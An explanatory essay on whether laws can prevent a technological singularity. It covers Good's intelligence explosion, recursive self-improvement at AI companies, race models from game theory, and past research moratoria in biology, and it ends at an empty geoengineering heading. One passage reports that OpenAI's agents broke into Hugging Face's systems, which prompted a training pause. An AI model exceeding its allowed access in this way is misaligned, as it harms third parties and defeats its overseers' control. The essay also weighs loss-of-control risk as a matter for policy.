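# Can Regulation Prevent a Technological Singularity? The Arguments For and Against Controlling AI Research

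## What is a singularity, and what would it mean to regulate research?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence smarter than humans drives progress so fast that people can no longer predict or steer human affairs. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century, and for decades it interested mainly mathematicians and science-fiction writers. It has since become a question for legislators, because the companies that build the most capable AI systems now use those systems to help build the next ones. Some people want governments to restrict that research. Others would regulate only how people use AI, not how they study or develop it. Still others doubt that any law could prevent a singularity, if one is possible at all.

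### From the intelligence explosion to recursive self-improvement

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He reasoned that once people had a machine good enough at design, they could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In the better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine would design better machines than any human could, those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided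 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The 1966 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Writers today more often speak of superintelligence, meaning an AI system that clearly exceeds the best humans at most kinds of intellectual work. But an intelligence explosion could start with a narrower system. Good's 1959 loop requires only a machine that designs machines better than people do, even if it is bad at diplomacy or surgery. A law that applies only to superintelligent systems could therefore take effect after the loop has begun.

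Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the outcome its familiar name. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The word was older; the mathematician Stan Ulam had recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Such intelligence might come from computers, from large networks together with their users, from very close links between people and machines, or from biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

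An intelligence explosion, a process in machine design, is easily confused with a singularity, a condition of human affairs. The explosion could proceed some way inside a laboratory while life outside changed slowly. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives some everyday reasons for this: more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election date set by a constitution.

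The same essay restates Good's loop using the term that now dominates the debate, recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build more capable AI systems that then do the same. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that this has not happened and is not inevitable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it more loosely, for the process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI. Recursive self-improvement is already under way by OpenAI's definition but not by Anthropic's, so a statute that banned it without defining it would outlaw either current practice or nothing that yet exists. Calling the process "full" only when no human takes part helps distinguish the two meanings. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen et al., 2026), a survey, identifies measuring self-improvement well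 enough for governance as the area with the fewest researchers.

Even a small share of human work can limit how much AI speeds up research. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI did 90 percent of the work of research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would run ten times as fast. If AI did 99 percent, it would run a hundred times as fast. If people did none of the work, this limit would disappear, and Anthropic expects that the pace would then depend on compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI) and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods. The company has already run into a small version of the human bottleneck, since its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

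Many people in the field think the full version is a long way off. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, stresses the gap between agents (AI systems that use software tools to work through tasks of many steps) that carry out engineers' requests and agents that manage the entire effort themselves. The article cites Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, on bottlenecks in data and compute, and relays the suspicion that some of the excitement is marketing. Anthropic itself accepts that progress might stall, though it considers this unlikely.

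AI already does a large part of AI research under human direction. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the company estimates that for about a quarter of the work, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and that it does at least large chunks of more than 90 percent of the work. Anthropic found no measured category that Claude handles fully autonomously. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four human hours in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the independent evaluator METR put Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks at about double that of a year earlier.

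### The stages at which a rule can apply

Frontier research aims to make the most capable AI systems more capable, and most of it happens inside a few large companies. Whether a law affects this research depends on which stage the law regulates, from chip manufacturing to customers' use of AI systems.

AI research depends on chips and data centres, so a government can limit who obtains the hardware to test ideas without restricting the ideas themselves. Export controls are the standard example. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) recounts how the head of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly rebuked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for calling for controls on semiconductors bound for China.

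Once researchers have hardware, they run experiments, many of them at small scale, to test algorithms, mixtures of data and training methods. Regulation at this stage could be as mild as the law OpenAI wants, which would make AI companies track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement without forbidding any research. A much stricter law could prohibit a class of experiments.

The next stage is the large training run, in which a company uses a great deal of compute to produce one model. The typical legal tool is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty or a ban applies. Companies can also pause training without a law. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, after its agents broke into the systems of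 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI strengthened its security, testing and monitoring during the pause. A statute could require the same kind of pause under stated conditions.

A company can then use a trained model internally before any customer sees it, and a self-improvement loop would run at this stage. Anthropic already had more than 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. One suggestion for this stage, which Willison (2026) published on a blog, is that the company with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier work, while everyone else has access to it. This rule would take the best research tool away from the one company that could use it to advance the frontier.

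The next stage is release. A government can require tests before a company offers a model to the public, and block any model that fails. In Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, a 2025 newsletter, the journalist Shakeel Hashim suggested that a federal law on frontier safety might include testing and evaluation. This would regulate release if models had to pass the tests before going on sale. The final stage is use by customers. Hashim also mentions a draft bill that Senator Josh Hawley was reportedly circulating on AI companions, which are chatbots that people talk to for company. Such a law can change what a company sells without restricting its research.

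"Regulating innovation" could mean a rule at any of these points. *RSI Is the New AGI* calls a global pause in AI research a bad idea and favors improving fundamental technology as quickly as possible, but it does "wholeheartedly support regulation of dangerous applications". This position, usually called use-based regulation, accepts rules at the point of use and rejects them at the point of research. The opposing approach, research-level control, covers everything that happens before release, including experiments, algorithms, training and internal use. Chip controls don't fit neatly into either category because they affect research by restricting the hardware it needs.

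A law that regulated uses of AI but exempted research would be hard to apply to companies' internal use of their own models. When Claude writes code that goes into the next Claude, somebody is using a finished product and also doing frontier research. The legislature would have to decide whether to treat this as use or research, and the decision would matter because much of the work at the leading companies is now done this way.

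Who should write the rules is a separate dispute that arises at every stage. People who agree that internal use needs a limit, for example, may disagree about whether a company or a government should set it. In September 2026 Amodei called for government regulation and a broader slowdown by the industry. According to Ghaffary, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely. President Donald Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax and rejected new rules.

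### Four things "prevent" can mean

Preventing a singularity might mean stopping it forever, which would be very difficult. A ban would have to hold in every country and every later decade, and cover every route on Vinge's list, including computer networks and brain biology. Vinge thought the attempt hopeless because the advantages of automation are so great that forbidding it merely lets someone else develop it first.

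A law could instead aim to delay development, and Vinge's point is a much weaker objection to that. If the leading company is one year ahead of its nearest rival and a law halts only the leader, someone else still gets there first, but perhaps a year later than the leader would have. The value of that extra year depends on what people do with it. Anthropic says that slowing development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, because institutions and alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend) need time to catch up. The company distinguishes slowing down from a temporary pause, but both are forms of delay.

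Lowering the probability of a singularity is a third aim, and people often confuse it with delay. If, for illustration, the chance of a singularity were 20 percent each year, the chance of one within ten years would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A law that cut the yearly chance to 10 percent would lower the ten-year figure to about 65 percent, but the fifty-year figure would still be above 99 percent. Halving a steady yearly risk makes an early singularity less likely but barely changes the odds that one eventually happens. Those odds change only if the yearly chance keeps falling towards zero, whether through law or for some other reason.

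It might also fall for other reasons. Vinge described a future in which hardware stops improving because nobody manages to automate the design work, and the runaway never starts. Anthropic lists chip fabrication and electricity grid expansion among the possible limits. Restricting chips would tighten one of these limits. That could matter a great deal if chip supply were already holding back progress, but very little if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less compute.

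Finally, a rule can change who reaches a singularity and how safely. Although Vinge was fatalistic about stopping it, he held that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and so to make some outcomes less hostile than others. He compared this to starting an avalanche, and admitted that the right nudge may not be clear. As early as 1959, Good thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. A safety test before internal use is preventive in this sense, even if it never delays a developer by a day, because it is meant to prevent a bad singularity.

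An argument can succeed against one of these aims and fail against another. The most common objection to national rules is that other countries will carry on regardless. This is close to decisive against a permanent ban, unless every capable state joins and stays in. Against delay, its force depends on how far behind the other countries are. If the goal is a lower probability, the objection matters only to the extent that those countries could reach a singularity by themselves. If the goal is to change who arrives first, the objection becomes that the rule would do so, but might put the wrong developers ahead. Anthropic makes this argument about its own position, saying that one company could pause immediately but would mostly change who the front-runner is, and that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

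## Does it follow that whatever can be invented will be?

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood and feared the threat. He thought the competitive advantages of automation, whether economic, military or even artistic, would defeat both laws and customs against it. Thirty years later, shortly after Sam Altman called for a global licensing system for AI, the libertarian columnist Thomas Knapp came to the same conclusion in the Garrison Center's *Regulatory Capture Won’t Stop the Singularity*. Knapp argued that some governments would openly ignore such a system, others would secretly evade it, and those most successful at this would get the benefits of AI first.

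Put together, the two texts give an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. A singularity is possible.
2. Each advance towards it gives whoever makes the advance a compelling advantage.
3. Many actors are able to pursue it.
4. No law binds all of them.
5. Therefore a law can change who gets there first, but not whether anyone does.

The premises describe conditions at a given moment, so they support a conclusion about the whole future only if those conditions last. Until the technology is invented, the advantage has to remain compelling, there have to be many actors, and some of them have to remain beyond the reach of the law.

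Knapp also made the bolder claim that if a singularity is going to happen, it will happen whatever anyone does. If it is going to happen, then trivially it will, but it doesn't follow that nobody could prevent it. A house may be going to burn down only because nobody will call the fire brigade. Knapp argues from history that our ancestors began using tools at least 3.3 million years ago, people went on to make tools that cracked nuts and travelled faster than they could, and so tools that think better than people were bound to follow. But this history leaves out any inventions people decided against, and for nearly all of those 3.3 million years nobody was trying to prevent the next tool.

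### Possible, eventual and soon

Vinge did not take the possibility of a singularity for granted. He described a 1992 workshop at the computer company Thinking Machines, where most participants thought hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If that minority was right, Vinge wrote, "we might never see a Singularity". His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* also lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" AI systems now do much of the research at leading companies, which makes a singularity far easier to believe in than it was then, but doesn't settle whether progress will keep accelerating or level off.

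Even if a singularity is possible, concluding that it will happen requires a general principle about technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) offered a careful one in *The Future of Humanity*. According to his technological completion conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, provided that scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease". He reasons that general progress keeps making neglected problems easier, either by opening an indirect route or by providing better instruments and deeper understanding, until the direct route takes very little effort.

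The conjecture's condition concerns science and technology as a whole. If a country banned AI research but kept its neuroscientists and chip designers at work, the conjecture would still apply, and Bostrom would expect the forbidden capability to arrive by another path. But he also named two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that people never achieve it, however long they try. Or it might depend on one particular technology that people could develop but never do, even though other research continues. A successful permanent ban would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that bans must fail is assuming the point in dispute.

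Bostrom added that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. A government could in principle know how to start an intelligence explosion and choose not to. But everyone who had the knowledge would have to make that choice again every year.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace how the stronger prediction developed. When Vinge first declared the singularity inevitable, in 1983, he thought the process leading to it was unpredictable and unimportant. He made the claim about human competitiveness only in 1993. Fisher and Severini call people who think the transformation is bound to come "strong transformationalists" and those who think it merely likely, such as Bostrom, "weak" ones. A legislator can accept the weak view and still think a law worthwhile, because it might make the transformation less likely.

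Neither version includes a date. Vinge's forecast of 2005 to 2030 rested mainly on the trend in computer hardware, and he could be right about either the date or the outcome and wrong about the other. People have long extrapolated such trends. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams derived a law of acceleration from the growth of coal extraction, under which progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Predictions that growth will level off have been no more accurate. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a leading critic of singularity forecasts, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of people; in the United States it has since passed 90 percent.

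Some evidence also suggests that research gets harder as it goes on. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. A society would then have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep progressing at the same rate. AI agents could supply that effort and more, which is what recursive self-improvement would amount to. A singularity may therefore still be within reach, but the estimate suggests that its timing depends heavily on how freely companies may use AI to do research, which a law can affect.

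### When building pays and when it doesn't

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that each advance brings a compelling advantage. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) contrasted two responses to the fear that somebody will build a machine that seizes control of the world. One is to build a safer machine first, and the other is to try to stop anyone from building one that would seize control. In *Time* in 2023, she described the worry behind the first response, that if a careful laboratory pauses, a reckless one may end up controlling the future.

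A game with two players makes the worry precise. Each side either builds or refrains, and higher numbers are better.

| This side | The rival | Payoff to this side if building is safe | Payoff to this side if anyone's building ruins everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | Refrains | 4 | 0 |
| Refrains | Refrains | 3 | 3 |
| Builds | Builds | 2 | 0 |
| Refrains | Builds | 1 | 0 |

If building is safe, a side whose rival refrains gets 4 points by building and 3 by refraining. A side whose rival builds gets 2 by building and 1 by refraining. Building is one point better either way, so both sides build and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation Vinge had in mind.

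In the other game, if either side builds, the result is ruin and everyone scores 0. If both refrain, each gets 3. Neither side ever has a reason to build, but a side that is certain its rival will build has no reason to refrain either, since it will score 0 whatever it does.

This matters for Vinge's most sweeping claim, about governments in deadly fear of the technology. If all of them believed that anyone's success would destroy them, they would be playing the second game, and the competitive advantage he relied on would disappear. His claim holds only if governments fear the technology but fear a rival's possession of it more, or if there are private builders whom no government can stop.

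Most people who worry about AI put the chance of ruin somewhere between zero and certainty. Suppose each project that goes ahead has a chance r of ruining everyone, independently of the other. Building against a rival that refrains is worth 4 × (1 − r), while refraining as well is worth 3, so refraining is better once r exceeds 25 percent. Against a rival that builds, refraining is worth 1 × (1 − r) and building is worth 2 × (1 − r)², because both projects must avoid ruin. Refraining is better here once r exceeds 50 percent. Both sides therefore build when r is below 25 percent, match each other's choice when it is between 25 and 50 percent, and refrain when it is above 50 percent. These thresholds depend on how bad ruin is, and they fall to about 7 and 8 percent if ruin is scored at −10 instead of 0.

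In the middle range, the problem is trust more than greed. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind. They start from the assumptions that usually motivate racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that under these assumptions, a race raises the risks of great-power war, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy, so cooperation serves each state better.

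Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, worked out where the boundaries lie in a fuller model. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure drawn from surveys of AI experts, and pausing carries none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and catastrophe costs both states C. The model also includes technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is small, the more capable state almost always wins.

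Write s for the safety of racing (0.85), L for a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice, and B for the boost that racing gives, which equals (1 − s)/σ. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1,

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

For two evenly matched states, with the winner taking everything (W = 1) and σ at 0.1, the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. Between the thresholds, a race and a joint pause are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, so states that are less sure who would win a race have more reason to pause.

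Vinge's conclusion comes closest to being right when the contest is uneven. If the leading state has a 90 percent chance of winning and C is 2, the leader prefers to pause and the laggard prefers to race, whatever the other does. By pausing, the leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 percent to about 33 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion. Restraint on one side therefore changes the odds, though the state that paused still wins about two times in three.

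The model has limits that matter for the inevitability argument. In the model, somebody always reaches superintelligence, even if both states pause, so a "moratorium" means a slower, safer route rather than a permanent ban. The states move only once, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. None of this overturns the central result that self-interest does not always favor racing.

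Shared danger does not always lead to restraint either. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks), the first state or company to deploy receives

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.

Here π is the chance that the AI does what its makers intend, V is its value, S is the share that goes to the runner-up, D is the loss from a global catastrophe and I is the investment. A catastrophe would also harm the runner-up, so a player that expects its rival to deploy can't avoid the danger by abstaining, and may take a gamble that it would refuse if it were alone. The paper's term for the conditions where this happens is the "suicide region". By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research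 organisation RAND, found that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. The difference depends largely on whether a player thinks its own restraint would affect what the other does.

### Which game do the players think they are in?

Governments act on the payoffs they perceive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects evidence that American leaders believe they are in the first game. President Trump has declared that "whoever wins AI, wins", and in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues doubt, however, that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

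*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often presented AI development as unavoidable. At one hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said he did not think a pause was "going to happen". According to the study, believing that AI development is unavoidable makes a legislator's job easier, because nobody has to decide whether to permit something that will happen anyway.

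The public seems closer to the second game. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. In another poll, 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. Roussel and colleagues see official opinion moving the same way, and cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. But signing a declaration requires little of a government, so it is weak evidence that the government would give up an advantage it thought it could win.

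A race to build AI does not prove that winning it would be worthwhile. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) grants that companies and countries are moving fast and say they are racing, but disputes that moving fast is clearly good for them, even from a selfish point of view. They may have misjudged the payoffs, in which case better evidence about the danger could slow them without any change in the technology or the law.

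The claim that nobody can stop a singularity is partly self-fulfilling. In both of the simple games, a government convinced that its rival will build has no reason to refrain, and Fisher and Severini argue that belief in a coming transformation itself creates pressure to move first. That is a good reason to ask for strong evidence before repeating the claim to legislators. Fear on one side is not enough to stop both governments from building, however, because a government that expects a prize will still build even if its rival expects ruin.

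### Can everyone be bound?

The remaining premises concern how many actors there are and whether a law can reach them. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, an overview of the older literature, cites arguments on both sides. John McGinnis argued in 2010 that AGI research was much harder to detect than nuclear weapons work because people could do it in a garage. Five years later Matthew Scherer replied that governments and large corporations were becoming more prominent in the field, which made it easier to regulate. Scherer's view has held up better on the number of actors, since a few large companies now do most frontier research. People working in garages could still matter later if the methods became cheap enough. The overview also cites Kaushal and Nolan, who argued in 2015 that regulation gives a speed advantage to any project willing to skirt it.

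In that argument, as in Vinge's, a law removes a player from the game and leaves the others as they were. But laws also change payoffs. If the players in the earlier game, in which building is safe, are companies in the same country, a law could fine either of them 2 points for building. Building alone would then yield 2 points instead of 4, and building alongside the rival would yield 0 instead of 2. Refraining would be better by one point in both cases, and neither company would lose ground to the other. Any penalty greater than one point would have the same effect, provided that the authorities can detect building and are willing to punish it. No such authority exists between countries, so a treaty has to supply the penalty some other way. The fourth premise is therefore usually false within a single country but, for now, true of the world as a whole.

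The best-known dispute over restrictions that would bind everyone dates from 2000. Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were all dangerous because their products might copy themselves. The only realistic answer he could see was "relinquishment", limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He did not think this would be easy, because ideas can be copied freely, whereas uranium has to be mined and refined. And since companies were doing most of the work, inspectors would have to tell forbidden research from legitimate research inside private firms. Joy still thought this problem could be solved, and took hope from the American decision to abandon biological weapons.

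Joy's account of the Manhattan Project also suggests that rivalry does not explain everything. The project began out of fear that Hitler might get the bomb first, but it continued after Germany surrendered, mainly, in Joy's opinion, because of the momentum it had built up. Removing a rival may therefore not stop a project, but a government can interrupt momentum within its own country.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that giving up technological advancement would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology like a single programme, because it grew out of a general trend towards miniaturisation that many separate projects were pursuing. A broad ban, in his view, would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. Max More likewise argued in his reply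 to Joy, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, that nobody could stop every company, government and hidden group.

Yet Kurzweil accepted relinquishment "at the right level". He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that researchers should not develop physical devices that can replicate themselves in a natural environment. He also wanted oversight by regulators, and described his disagreement with Joy as one about "granularity". This is a large concession from someone who thought the general advance inevitable, because he believed engineers would be able to make such a device and still wanted them not to.

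A narrow prohibition is more likely to work than a broad one because people give up less by obeying it. Researchers who give up free-living replicators keep nearly all the benefits of nanotechnology, so they have little to gain by cheating. It is much less certain that this would be true of AI research. A government might forbid AI systems to design and train their successors without human involvement, and allow everything else. But if that kind of development turned out to hold most of the commercial and military value, even this narrow rule would require researchers to give up a great deal. Vinge expected a similar problem. He thought that any rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favor the more dangerous version.

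### How the odds add up

Even where some actors stay outside the law, their number matters. If ten actors each have an independent 5 percent chance per year of bringing about a singularity, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 percent. If a law or treaty leaves only two actors at work, that chance falls to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

Vinge could answer that the two will eventually succeed, since a constant yearly chance of success makes that almost certain. The law would still delay the first success, raising the average wait from about two and a half years to about ten.

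The independence assumption makes the inevitability argument look stronger than it is, because all ten actors might be stuck on the same missing discovery or on a barrier that nobody can pass. If there were a 20 percent chance that a singularity is impossible, the probability that at least one of the ten succeeds within ten years would drop from 99.4 percent to just under 80 percent, and adding more actors could not raise it above 80.

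The assumption that each actor's yearly chance stays at 5 percent matters even more. Two actors together start with a yearly chance of 9.75 percent. If this combined chance halves every year, to about 4.9 percent, then 2.4 percent, and so on, multiplying the chances of failure in every future year gives about an 82 percent chance that the invention never happens, even though the yearly chance never reaches zero.

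A slower decline would not be enough. If the combined chance were 9.75 percent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, it would still shrink towards zero. But the total risk would reach about 40 percent after a century and 52 percent after a thousand years, and would keep rising towards certainty. The total risk stays short of certainty only if the yearly chances, added up for ever, come to a finite sum. That sum is 19.5 percentage points with yearly halving, but it grows without limit in the slower case.

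The inevitability argument therefore fails if the yearly chance falls fast enough. Halving every year is a steep decline; by the eleventh year the two actors' combined chance would be below one in ten thousand. But cheaper chips and better methods make research easier, so under an unchanging law the yearly chance would probably rise. To prevent a singularity for good, restrictions would have to tighten faster than the technology spread, or people would have to stop wanting to build it. Vinge and Knapp give reasons to doubt that either will happen, but those are political judgments that do not follow from the mere possibility of a singularity.

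## Has society ever held back a technology at the research stage?

Scientists and governments have held back research several times, usually for a few years and on a narrow set of experiments. In each case, someone asked or ordered researchers not to take the next step, or refused to fund it, so these cases are relevant to the inevitability argument. Most come from biology, and they range from a voluntary pause that everyone kept to a treaty that one of its main sponsors broke from the start.

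### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA out of one organism and joining it to the DNA of another. Some worried that a harmless bacterium with the wrong gene in it might become resistant to antibiotics or cause cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a small group that included James Watson published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the request covered work with animal tumour viruses and work that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

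No law backed the request for a moratorium, and many scientists protested. Yet everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met lawyers, journalists and officials at the Asilomar conference centre in California and decided that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its guidelines the following year.

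Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments since Asilomar without documented harm to public health, and that those who had thought the work harmless were right. In Berg's view, the moratorium won the public's trust and helped scientists avoid restrictive national legislation. It is a weak precedent for stopping a technology, because the people at Asilomar "had a stake in having the science move forward" and paused so that they could continue the work.

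Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, such as those over stem cells and genetically modified crops, because economic self-interest and entrenched moral positions now get in the way. There was already some commercial interest in 1974, though. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one of the experiments that alarmed biologists also encouraged entrepreneurs, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium. But nobody had a product to sell yet, so the seven-month wait did the future industry very little harm.

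### Gain-of-function research on viruses

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other pathogen a new property, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how a pandemic might begin. In 2012 two groups reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A year-long moratorium on H5N1 research followed, as The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* recounts. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding a broader class of experiments. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* defined the class as projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air.

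Because the pause worked through grants, it bound only researchers who took federal money. It lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case review under eight criteria. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the bird flu studies, planned to propose experiments that the pause had blocked, according to *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. One of the criteria required that no safer method could answer the same question. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought this was weak, because a scientist could ask whether one particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets. Only the dangerous experiment could answer that, so every such proposal would meet the criterion.

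The reviewers saw only four proposals, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. Two were projects that the pause had interrupted. Their funding resumed in 2019 with changes to reduce the risk, so the actual delay was more than four years. Reviewers turned down the dangerous parts of the other two. Perhaps few scientists wanted to do this work, or perhaps funding agencies referred only a fraction of it for review.

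The U.S. government returned to prohibition in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) denies federal money to research that aims at, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, if significant harm to society could result. Federally funded scientists who find mid-project that their work may fit this definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research by American institutions would require a new statute.

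CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the microbiologists' professional society warned that the broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Even some scientists who favor tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Twelve years after the first funding pause, the American government still controls this research mainly by deciding what to fund.

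### Human cloning and heritable genome editing

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. Many countries then made human cloning a crime, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it. In the almost thirty years since Dolly was announced, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, which showed that primates can be cloned. It is hard to say how much of this restraint is due to the law, because cloning often fails in animals and very few people want a cloned child.

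Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way the resulting person can pass on. Laws in many countries forbade it, and most scientists agreed that it was too dangerous to try. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos that became twin girls. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. One scientist was able to break the restraint, but no other group has publicly done the same since.

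Companies are now trying to reopen the question of whether to edit human embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports on a visit to Origin Genomics in New York, which tests gene editors on stem cells from embryos donated by families with inherited diseases. American law still forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but it does not prohibit this earlier work. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes an accelerating commercial push, with three startups reported in 2025 to have ambitions in the field. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and co-founder Cathy Tie went on to start Origin.

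Cloning and embryo editing require similar laboratory skills and have met similar legal resistance. The main difference is that editing has potential customers, since couples who carry a serious genetic disease may want healthy children badly enough to pay for it. Restraint looks increasingly fragile for editing, though it looks secure for cloning.

### Outdoor geoengineering experiments

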